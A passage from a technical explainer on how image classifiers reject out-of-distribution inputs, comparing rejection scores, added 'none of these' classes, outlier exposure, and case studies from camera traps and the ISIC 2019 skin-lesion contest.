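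Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish three errors: accepting an OOD image, assigning an image to the wrong known class, and rejecting an image that belongs to a known class. They study systems that compare a new sample with a gallery of known classes, as in face recognition, and estimate the risk of each decision after the system has made it. For the pasture image, answering "cow" carries a 0.965 risk that the image is OOD and a 0.005 risk that it shows a horse or a boat. Rejecting the image carries a 0.035 risk that it belongs to a known class. With equal weights, the risks for a decision add up to the probability that it is wrong, as in Chow's analysis, but users can adjust the weights.

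They also add a penalty for a mistake that these probabilities can miss. For example, a badly blurred photograph of a known face may look so unlike the gallery that the system rejects it very confidently. The penalty is high when the photograph doesn't point to any particular unknown person either, which suggests poor quality rather than a stranger. In tests on nine image, audio and text datasets, the resulting score ranked doubtful decisions best or joint best in every image and audio comparison and in most text comparisons.

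Chow's rule also treats every source of doubt alike. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, reject an image only if the doubt comes from a shortage of training data. They estimate the regret, which is the classifier's expected loss minus that of an ideal classifier that knew the true probabilities, and reject the image if the regret exceeds the cost of rejection. Suppose a classifier has seen few photographs of a rare deer and has a 30% chance of mislabelling one, where the ideal classifier would have a 5% chance. The regret is 0.25, so at a cost of 0.2 the classifier rejects the photograph. It labels the animal in fog, where the regret is 0 because even the ideal classifier would be wrong half the time. The rule is therefore useful for finding where more training data would help, but it is a poor safeguard by itself when wrong labels are costly.

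Kalan and colleagues also use error limits, with a separate limit for each of two classes. A hospital might tolerate missing 1% of high-risk patients and wrongly flagging 5% of healthy ones. A classifier that must decide every case may be unable to meet both limits, but one that can abstain may be able to. The aim is to abstain as seldom as possible. They prove that the excess over the lowest possible abstention rate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. No method can do substantially better without further assumptions. Their analysis covers only in-distribution cases, so a hospital would still need another way to catch a scan of the wrong organ.

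## Choosing a score to reject on

The best rule for rejecting an image weighs both the chance that its label is wrong and the odds that it shows none of the known classes. A standard classifier's softmax outputs estimate the chance of a wrong label, but it has no output that estimates those odds. Engineers therefore calculate a score from numbers the network already produces and test whether it tends to be higher for out-of-distribution images.

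### Five common scores

Some scores use the logits, and others use the features, which are the hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. In the table, aₖ is the logit for class k, pₖ is its softmax probability and z is the list of features for the image. A higher score always means the image is more suspect.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
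| Softmax confidence | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | How much doubt is there between the known classes? |
| Maximum logit | −maxₖ aₖ | How weak is the evidence for the best class? |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(aₖ) | How weak is the evidence for all the known classes together? |
| Mahalanobis distance | minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) | How far are the features from the nearest class average, given their usual spread? |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z₍ₘ₎‖ | How far are the features from those of the m-th most similar training image? |

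The maximum-logit and energy scores depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Subtracting 5 from each logit in the earlier cow example (5.7, 3.9 and 0) leaves the softmax confidence at 0.86 but raises the maximum-logit score from −5.7 to −0.7 and the energy score from −5.86 to −0.86. Both scores would therefore detect an image that weakened the evidence for every class equally.

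Ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits, because the loss depends only on the softmax outputs. Only experiments can show whether OOD images tend to have lower logits.

In the Mahalanobis formula, μₖ is the average of the features over the training images of class k, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary around those averages. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the cow average in the more variable feature scores (2/2)² = 1. An image 2 units away in the other feature scores (2/0.5)² = 16, because training images rarely differ that much in that feature.

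Two variants appear in many recent tests. Mahalanobis++ rescales each feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the image's distance to the average of the whole training set, so features that vary a lot across all images count for less.

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of each class. If photographs of cows form two clusters, such as close-ups and distant herds, an image in either cluster scores low, even though the average of all cows may lie in the empty space between them. The disadvantage is that the system must store and search the features of many training images.

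### When confidence carries no information about the missing class

Narasimhan and colleagues base their proof against softmax confidence on a task in which one class is missing from the training set. In one of their examples there are ten classes, nine of them known, and the nine are equally likely for every image. Let q be the probability that the image shows the missing class. Each known class then has a probability of (1 − q)/9. An ideal classifier divides this by 1 − q, the probability that any known class is present, so its confidence is always 1/9:

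| Probability of the missing class | Probability of each known class | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.111 |

If the costs set the limit on q at 0.6, the classifier should reject the last image in the table and accept the other two. A threshold on confidence can't do this, because it either accepts or rejects all three.

Confidence can also rank images in the wrong order, as it did with the animal in fog and the empty pasture. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, among images whose most likely known class has the same true probability, confidence always rises with the probability of "none", meaning that the image belongs to no known class. Suppose "cow" is the most likely known class in two photographs, with a true probability of 0.2 in each, and the probability of "none" is 0.5 for the first and 0.78 for the second.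 The classifier's confidence is then 0.4 for the first and 0.91 for the second.

Rejecting confident images does not solve the problem, because the correct cut-off varies by image and depends on true probabilities that the classifier does not have.

The maximum logit can fail in the same way. In a simulation with four Gaussian clusters, one of them left out of training, points from the left-out cluster tended to have higher confidence and higher maximum logits than points from the three used in training.

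These examples prove that the scores can fail, but they don't show how often they fail on photographs. Real networks are often less confident on unfamiliar images, which is why softmax confidence usually detects such images better than chance on benchmarks.

### The objection that the scores measure something else

Li and colleagues argue that the problem affects every score computed from a classifier trained only on its own classes. Logit-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between those classes, and feature-based scores measure how unusual an image's features are. An image that shows none of the classes can still have ordinary features and be confidently assigned to one class.

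To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aircraft, cats and trucks) and showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. They also tested their example of a network trained only on cars and trucks, which labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

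Training on two or three classes gives a network little pressure to learn a wide range of features, so these examples favour the critique. Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested 14 ImageNet networks and found an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores. The average for softmax confidence was 66.5%. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD (objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of organisms). Striped patterns were especially hard to detect, and the logit-based scores did little better than guessing on them.

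For scores based on features, Li and colleagues tried to determine how much of the error came from the network's features and how much came from the way the score used them. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell ImageNet features from OOD features. Unlike an ordinary score, the oracle was trained on examples of the OOD images, yet it still misclassified some of them as ImageNet images. They call this error irreducible for any score based on the same features. That claim may be too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw flat boundaries and a more flexible one might separate more of the images.

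The Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, partly because it uses many features that are irrelevant to the OOD images in question. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right combinations requires knowing which OOD images to expect.

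### Ensembles, larger networks and generative models

Engineers can train a group of networks, called an ensemble, separately on the same task and use the disagreement between them as a measure of doubt. Related Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible weights for one network. Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the plausible networks agree, even though OOD images can still appear. They trained a Bayesian final layer to tell aircraft, dogs and trucks apart. With more training images, it became worse at detecting OOD images, and its performance ended up close to that of an ordinary single network.

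This argument assumes that enough data determines a single set of weights. Large networks can fit the same training images with many different weights, so the members of an ensemble might still disagree about unfamiliar images. The experiment doesn't test this because it varied only a linear final layer.

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, including some that help to distinguish OOD images, but improvement on ImageNet-OOD was slow. Even for the largest network, a DINOv2 vision transformer trained on a vast collection of internet images, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the best ordinary score had a lower AUROC than the oracle.

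A generative model estimates how common an image is among the training images, but the best rule needs the density ratio, which also depends on how common the image is among OOD images. Li and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number. The in-distribution numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the OOD numbers follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the in-distribution numbers assigns 2 and −2 the same density. However, 2 is about seven times as common among the OOD numbers as among the in-distribution ones, while −2 is about 400 times as common among the in-distribution ones. A very inaccurate model, centred far to the left of 0, would rank the numbers correctly.

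They found similar conflicts in real models. Making a model of ImageNet features less accurate improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the type used in many image generators, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct the textures from noisy versions although it had never trained on them, so its reconstruction error did not distinguish them from in-distribution images.

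### Where the scores still help

Scores can have conceptual flaws and still remove many OOD images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports the following FPR95 values for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tested on images unlike its classes:

| Score | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43% | 61% | 50% |
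| Energy | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 43% | 72% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 34% | 49% | 40% |

Energy accepted about a quarter fewer OOD images than softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four scores on textures and by far the worst on the other two collections. When Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, softmax confidence accepted 70% of the iNaturalist images instead of 43%, presumably because the choice of photographs or the trained weights differed. A published FPR95 is therefore a poor guide to performance on another set of images, even for the same score and type of network.

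Broader comparisons also found no single best score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting mislabelled in-distribution images. The best score for OOD images depended on the network type and on how far the images were from the known classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on images containing artefacts and found that changing the artefact's colour reduced the performance of feature-based methods more than that of confidence-based ones.

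Some apparent failures come from the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used test that counted one of the network's own training classes as OOD. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats this as separate from the problem Li and colleagues identified and does not dispute their argument.

Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, rejecting on the maximum logit let through 80% of OOD images with a ResNet-50 but only 45% with the largest DINOv2 network. They also compared 54 networks and found a jump in performance among those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Those networks had probably seen the supposedly unknown objects before. This is a flaw in the test, but it also suggests that pretraining a network on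 the kinds of object users are likely to photograph by mistake would help in practice.

### Combining two scores

Softmax confidence is good at finding likely errors among in-distribution images, and other scores are often better at finding OOD images. A double-score method adds the two:

s(x) = s_error(x) + μ · s_OOD(x)

The number μ sets the weight of the OOD score. The resulting rule has the same form as the best rule, but it uses estimates of the chance of error and the density ratio p_O(x)/p_I(x).

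Franc and colleagues (2023) combined softmax confidence with the nearest-neighbour distance. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the combination had an AUROC of 0.896, the same as the nearest-neighbour distance alone and higher than the 0.871 of softmax confidence. At 80% coverage, the classifier mislabelled 0.652% of the accepted in-distribution images with the combination, compared with 0.665% with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.676% with softmax confidence. This reduction in errors was tiny, and Franc and colleagues chose the combination's extra parameter, μ, to suit the evaluation images, which favours the combination over the single scores.

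Narasimhan and colleagues reported larger but less consistent gains on ImageNet. Their OOD score was the residual, which measures how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions in which training features vary. They judged each method by a combined rate of wrong labels and accepted OOD images, averaged over different rejection rates. Compared with softmax confidence, the double score cut this rate from 0.241 to 0.145 when the OOD images were faces, and from 0.227 to 0.191 when they were scenes from the Places collection. It beat softmax confidence on five of the eight OOD collections and did worse on the other three. When they replaced the residual with the sum of the absolute values of the features, the double score did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. They acknowledge that the method is limited by the quality of its density ratio estimate.

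In *SCOD*, their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues learned that ratio from data. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features to distinguish in-distribution images from an unlabelled mixture, half of which was OOD, and calculated the ratio from its output. For comparison, they also used ASH, an existing score that removes most of the weaker features before computing the energy. The table gives the average of the selective risk and the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The in-distribution collection was ImageNet:

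| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| ASH | 19.0% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| Softmax confidence and ASH | 18.7% | 13.5% | 6.8% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Learned ratio | 14.3% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| Softmax confidence and learned ratio | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.5% |

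Adding softmax confidence to ASH made almost no difference. The learned ratio did badly alone, because it doesn't help reject in-distribution images with wrong labels, but adding it to softmax confidence cut the combined rate by about 40 to 65%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a good estimate of the ratio, which required a sample of OOD images. Each sample came from the same collection as the OOD test images but contained different images.

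### Results from 2026

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, give a reason to be cautious about gains of this kind. A classifier that has seen half of the Textures collection may recognise the other half because it has learned what that collection looks like, without having learned to recognise unknown things in general. To measure this, they fitted various scores on half of an OOD collection and tested them on the other half. They then fitted the same scores on all the other OOD collections and tested them on the one they had left out. The table shows the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 types of CIFAR-100 network:

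| What the score was fitted to | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All features, linear | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The linear score on all the features looked nearly perfect on ImageNet when it had been fitted on part of the collection. On a new collection, it lost about three-quarters of its advantage over VarRatio, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than VarRatio. The amount of inflation depended mainly on whether the fitted score could use information about which known classes an image was close to. The 13 summary measures leave this information out, and fitting on them inflated the results much less. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation collection, as many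 researchers do, caused no inflation.

The learned ratio from *SCOD* is also fitted to the network's features, though Lee and Kang did not test it. Franc and colleagues tested it on collections they had partly used to fit it. Its gains could shrink if the OOD images changed, but they might last in a system that keeps receiving the same sort of unwanted picture, such as a fixed camera that mostly photographs one empty hillside.

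VarRatio itself is one of the strongest scores that need no OOD images. Lee and Kang compute the Mahalanobis distance dₖ to every class, using features of length 1, and combine the smallest distance with the variance of the distances:

S(x) = log minₖ dₖ − log Varₖ(dₖ)

The score is high for an image that is far from every class and about equally far from all of them. It did better than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 types of network.

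Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from an early and a late layer, then adjusts the result with a small network. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution collection, Ray reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for this method, compared with 0.897 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. Ray trained the small network partly on 5,000 images of house numbers, and one of the three OOD tests used other images from the same collection. The comparison therefore has the weakness that Lee and Kang describe, and the method's lead may be smaller on new kinds of image.

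The hardest recent test uses mistakes in ImageNet's own labels. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 validation images whose subject is outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". It tests 21 scores on eight networks trained or adapted to classify ImageNet. The best combination, relative Mahalanobis++ on the very large DINOv3-7B network, had an FPR95 of 64.4%. The best score on ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 80.2%. Mahalanobis-family scores did best on six of the eight networks, though mostly by small margins.

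These images are hard partly because the people who labelled ImageNet also got them wrong. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, so the networks probably learned to treat some of these objects as members of the known classes. For another strong network, EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on this test was 3.8 times that on NINCO, an earlier collection of unknown objects. The low scores show that close relatives of the known classes are hard to reject. They are not direct evidence about empty scenes, because Rozumnyi and colleagues kept only images with a clearly identifiable object.

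## Training a classifier to answer "none of these"

Rejection scores depend on what a network happened to learn while being trained to distinguish its known classes. Engineers can instead change the training by adding a class for everything else, teaching the network to give low-confidence predictions on sample OOD images, or pasting objects onto random backgrounds so that grass no longer predicts cows. Only the added class gives the network an output that means "none of these", and its usefulness depends on which images the engineers collect for it.

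### Adding a class for everything else

A classifier for cows, horses and boats has three outputs. To let it answer "none of these", engineers add a fourth output, collect images that show none of the three, label them "none" and train as usual. Softmax then divides by a sum that includes the fourth term, so the network can give all three known classes low probabilities at once. For the empty pasture, an ideal network trained on the right mixture of images would output the true probabilities, 0.03 for "cow" and 0.965 for "none", which the three-class network could not output.

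The new output also estimates the odds that the best rejection rule requires. Let s be the share of "none" images in the training set, and let p_S(x) measure how common images like x are among them. The ideal output for "none", t(x), then satisfies

t(x) / (1 − t(x)) = s / (1 − s) · p_S(x) / p_I(x)

The best rule uses the same product, but with π and p_O(x), the share and density of the OOD images that arrive in use. Engineers who know the share of "none" images both in training and in use can correct for the difference. Suppose "none" images made up half of the training set but will make up only a tenth of the images in use. The odds of "none" are then nine times lower in use, so an output of 0.9 for "none", which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes even odds, or a probability of 0.5.

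If the training images labelled "none" include no empty pastures, nothing in training teaches the network to label an empty pasture "none", however many it encounters afterwards.

Warden notes that engineers must choose which images to put in the "unknown" class, and how many of each kind, from an almost limitless supply of images that contain none of the known classes. Close relatives of the known classes are especially hard to handle. If engineers put an unlisted breed of dog in the "unknown" class, and it looks nearly identical to a listed breed, the network will probably start rejecting dogs that it used to label correctly.

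Li and colleagues tested how far an added class generalises, using images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. They then tested it on the remaining classes. The added class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

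This is expected given the training task. A network can separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers using any animal-like feature, and hamsters have such features too. The test is harsh because two kinds of object are a very small sample of everything else. A sample with hundreds of kinds would probably have included some small furry animals. It would still have gaps, and the network's behaviour there would depend on which known or unknown examples the new image resembled.

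### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure also uses sample OOD images but keeps the original list of classes. Engineers train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it receives one of the samples, called outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced the method in 2018. Training minimises the loss

L = average of −log p_y(x) over known images + α · average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) over outliers

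Here p_y(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y of a known image x, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of known classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 1/K.

Suppose the empty pasture is one of the outliers. The three-class network's outputs for it are 0.855, 0.142 and 0.003, so its term in the second average is 2.64. Equal outputs of 1/3 would give 1.10, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence on pastures down towards 1/3, where a threshold on softmax confidence would reject them.

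The formula also shows a weakness. For an ideally trained network, minimising the loss at each image gives

pₖ(x) = (1 − w) · P(k | x) + w / K, where w = α · p_S(x) / (p_I(x) + α · p_S(x))

P(k | x) is the probability of class k given that the image shows a known class, and w rises towards 1 as the image becomes more typical of the outliers. The output therefore combines doubt about which class is present with doubt about whether any is, while an added "none of these" class keeps the two separate. If w is 0.68 for the pasture, the softmax confidence is 0.5, the same as for the animal in fog that is equally likely to be a cow or a horse. The output for "boat" is about 0.23 for the pasture and almost zero for the animal, but softmax confidence doesn't reflect this difference because it is only the largest output.

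Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using the TIN-597 dataset as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of unknown classes on most of their test datasets. It did not help with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, probably because the digits look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

Despite the improvement, accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it fell by more than 10 percentage points on altered images of the known classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images. A noisy photograph of a cat may resemble the outliers enough that the network no longer recognises the cat. They tested only one type of network and one outlier collection here, so the loss may be larger or smaller in other systems. But for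 a hospital that buys a new scanner, lower accuracy on slightly unusual scans could be a worse problem than occasionally labelling a scan of the wrong organ.

### Random backgrounds

Outlier exposure and added classes both require images without the known objects, whereas randomising the backgrounds requires only the original photographs and a way to cut out the objects. In the ImageNet-9 experiments, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label.

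The training worked as intended. The network's accuracy on background-only images was about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. It was 17.3 points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs when objects had random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when the background always came from the next class on the list. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the object. No other change to the training that Xiao and colleagues tried reduced the BG-gap nearly as much.

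Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, as expected if backgrounds help a classifier identify objects. The rough edges of the pasted objects may also have contributed.

None of this gives the network a way to reject an image. The Mixed-Rand network still has nine outputs, so it assigns every image to dog, fish or one of the other seven classes, even when the object has been removed. It predicts the missing object's class less often, but the classes it predicts instead are usually absent from the image too.

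A network trained on Mixed-Rand may still be confident about an empty scene, because every training image contained an object and so the training loss never penalised a confident answer to a scene without one. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise shows how badly a network can extrapolate. An ideal network would give each of the nine classes a probability of 1/9 when there is no object and the background is uninformative, and a confidence threshold would then reject the scene. Random backgrounds also don't help with unknown objects, because a network can ignore the desk behind a keyboard and still label the keyboard a damaged crop.

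Engineers could combine the methods by using the same backgrounds with and without objects, and labelling the empty versions "none". The network would then have to rely on the object, because the background would no longer distinguish a cow from an empty field. Careless editing might teach the network to recognise the pasted edges or filled-in holes instead. Camera traps produce such pairs without editing.

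### Empty camera-trap images

Moving plants and heat often set off camera traps when no animal is present. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports that an expert reviewed 127,669 images from a project in Kenya and found animals in only 19%. The rest were apparently misfires. Biologists therefore have many images for an "empty" class, taken by the same cameras and with the same trees, weather and lighting as the animal images.

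Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained a ResNet-18 on images from 18 studies in ten US states. The network had 58 classes for species and groups of species, plus one for empty images. The empty class had 907,096 training images, about a third of the total. On a held-out random tenth of the images, the network labelled 97% of the empty ones correctly, and 95% of the images it labelled "empty" were empty. If the proportion of empty images was the same as in the training set, the network wrongly labelled between 2% and 3% of the other images "empty".

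Those test images came from the same studies as the training images, so many probably showed the same views. Tabak and colleagues also trained a network that only decided whether an image contained an animal. It was 97.3% accurate on images from the same studies and between 90.6% and 94.1% accurate on collections from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The species network was between 36% and 91% accurate on other North American collections. The overseas figures need some caution because a network that labelled every image "empty" would be 81% accurate on the Kenyan photographs.

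Counting the two kinds of error separately is more informative. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier, trained on 1.4 million images, that removed 76% of empty images and wrongly discarded 3.8% of animal images. At these rates, people sorting 100,000 photographs with the Kenyan mix would have about 62,000 fewer empty images to look at but would lose about 700 of the 19,000 with animals. That loss may be acceptable for counting deer, but not for finding the last few members of a rare species.

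The method also needs a lot of labelled data. In *An automatic method for removing empty camera trap images using ensemble learning*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2021) warn that networks trained on small collections tend to label many animal images as empty.

Many biologists now use MegaDetector, a model Microsoft released in 2019 that draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles. An image counts as empty if no box has a high enough confidence. This often works at new sites without retraining, but in one collection from Arctic Alaska that Zhang and colleagues cite, MegaDetector missed 69% of the non-empty images, even at a fairly low confidence threshold of 0.25.

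Zhang and colleagues used MegaDetector to train a classifier on each new survey without labelling any images by hand. They labelled an image "empty" if the detector found almost nothing in it, or if it found the same faint object in exactly the same place in two consecutive frames. They labelled an image "animal" if the detector's confidence was above 0.85. They also pasted some of the detected animals into empty images, so that the training data included similar scenes with and without an animal. The trained network then classified the images for which the detector's results had been inconclusive.

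Their most accurate system combined this network with a second method, which compares an image with an empty one taken by the same camera at a similar time of day. The two methods disagreed on 7% to 9% of images in four collections from Africa and China, and a person had to look at those. Among the rest, the system discarded 1.4% to 4.0% of the images with animals or people and kept less than 1% of the empty ones. These error rates exclude the images that were hardest to classify, so they are not directly comparable with those of a system that must classify every image.

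SpeciesNet combines a detector, MegaDetector, which searches for animals, with a classifier that has an added "blank" label, according to Google's description of the software. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, report that SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of images containing animals in projects kept out of training. They do not report how often it finds an animal in an empty image, which is the error that a "blank" label should prevent.

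### The unknown category in ISIC 2019

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) tested much the same idea in a 2019 public contest. Entrants received 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight categories, including melanoma and other cancers. The test set had a ninth category for conditions outside those eight, but the organisers provided no training images for it. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, the ninth category made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, or about a quarter.

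*Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (Gessert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning entry. The team added a ninth class and trained it on 353 of their own images of healthy skin, warts, cysts, angiomas (small growths of blood vessels) and other harmless changes. They hoped the network would learn to put any unfamiliar lesion into this broad class. They weighted the training loss so that rare classes counted as much as common ones, so the small number of images did not by itself make the network less likely to use the new label.

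The winning system recognised only 1.6% of the unknown images, according to the organisers' analysis, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). Gessert and colleagues give 0.3%, apparently because they calculated the figure differently. The contest ranked entries by their average success rate over the nine categories, and the winner scored 63.6%. If its rate for the unknown category was 1.6%, it averaged about 71% on the other eight, close to the 72.5% that the team had measured in its own tests without the ninth category. The unknown images therefore account for nearly all of the drop from 72.5% to 63.6%.

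The choice of examples probably explains much of the failure. Combalia and colleagues found that the unknown category consisted mainly of scars and inflammatory conditions such as eczema and psoriasis, while Gessert and colleagues had trained their added class mostly on other things. The output of that class still partly separated unknown lesions from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.775, but it was rarely high enough for the system to choose "unknown" over all eight known categories.

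A second version of the system, which also used the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, did even worse. Its AUROC for unknown lesions was 0.612, and it recognised 0.0% of them by Gessert and colleagues' measure. None of the 353 training images for the added class came with age, sex or location. The team had tried to prevent the network from using this difference by randomly deleting a tenth of these details from the other images, but concluded that it had still learned to associate missing details with "unknown". Unlike the empty camera-trap images, the images for the added class differed from the known classes in a way unrelated to what they showed.

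Other entrants did not solve the problem either. Some used eight-class models that could reject every class, and others measured how widely the probabilities were spread. The 25 best entries correctly labelled an average of 11% of the unknown images, about what random guessing among nine labels would achieve. They also labelled 8% of squamous cell carcinomas, a known cancer, as unknown, so the label hardly distinguished unfamiliar lesions from difficult ones. They labelled 47% of the unknown images as one of three cancers, most often basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many of the unknown lesions. Most of the unknown lesions were harmless, so a clinic that relied on the labels might have biopsied many healthy patients.

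The task is hard for people too. In a separate comparison on part of the test set, 18 dermatologists recognised 26% of the unknown images as unknown, while the algorithms recognised 6%.

### When an added class is enough

An added class works well for camera traps because the unwanted images are common and mostly show the usual view without an animal. Biologists can collect thousands of them before training the network, and later ones will look similar. The skin-lesion teams had to guess which unlisted conditions would appear, and many of these resembled the listed diseases.

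Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They consider an "anything else" class the most natural way to give a classifier the output it lacks, if the examples in that class have something in common and represent the images the classifier will receive in use. They doubt that this is possible for self-driving cars, which keep encountering new kinds of object.

The plant-disease app falls between these cases. Warden suggests training a separate classifier to tell leaves from a random selection of other photographs, and running it before the disease classifier. If it finds no plant, the app reports that there are no crops in the picture. A random selection may be good enough because leaves look so unlike keyboards, faces and most other things people photograph by mistake. But the first classifier would accept a leaf with a disease the second wasn't trained to recognize, and that error would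 be harder for a farmer to notice.

Engineers can check whether their examples are varied enough by leaving one kind out of training at a time and testing on it. A skin-lesion team could train the added class on warts and cysts, then test it on scars. If the network rejects warts but labels scars as cancer, it has learned to recognise warts, and more photographs of warts are unlikely to help. Even a class that passes this test needs new examples when the source of the images changes, as when a biologist moves a camera from a forest to a beach.

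## Setting the threshold and testing it on scenes without the object

A rejection score has no effect until engineers choose a threshold, whether the score comes from an added "none" output or is computed from logits or features. The usual method needs no OOD images. Engineers hold out some in-distribution photographs from training, compute a score for each, and set the threshold so that 95% of the scores fall below it.

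Developers need held-out photographs to set the threshold, because networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training photographs would usually reject more than 5% of new ones. With only twenty held-out photographs, a single image can decide where the threshold goes. With 1,000, a threshold set to accept 95% of them will usually accept between about 93.6% and 96.4% of new photographs from the same source.

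Coverage of 95% doesn't show which photographs the system rejects. Suppose one cow photograph in twenty is taken on a beach, and these photographs get the highest scores because sand is unusual for cows. The system could then reject all of them and still accept 95% of cow photographs. Engineers therefore need enough photographs with unusual backgrounds to measure coverage on them separately.

The 95% figure is a convention, and the procedure doesn't limit how many OOD images the system accepts. Engineers who have sample OOD images can instead choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Franc and colleagues suggest plotting coverage against the share of OOD images accepted, then choosing from the combinations the system can achieve. The plot will be too optimistic if the sample is easier to reject than the OOD images that arrive in use.

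### Lakes without birds

Many tests use readily available image collections, such as house numbers or close-ups of textures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that some of these collections differ from the training photographs even in simple local statistics, so a system could reject them without recognising anything. A bird classifier that rejects every house number may therefore still label photographs of empty lakes as birds.

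Ming and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this in 2021. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds, a collection of cut-out birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. In three versions of the training set, the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50%, the background carries no information about the label. The table shows FPR95 for the energy score, averaged over four training runs:

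| Test images | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN (other scenes) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN (other scenes) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

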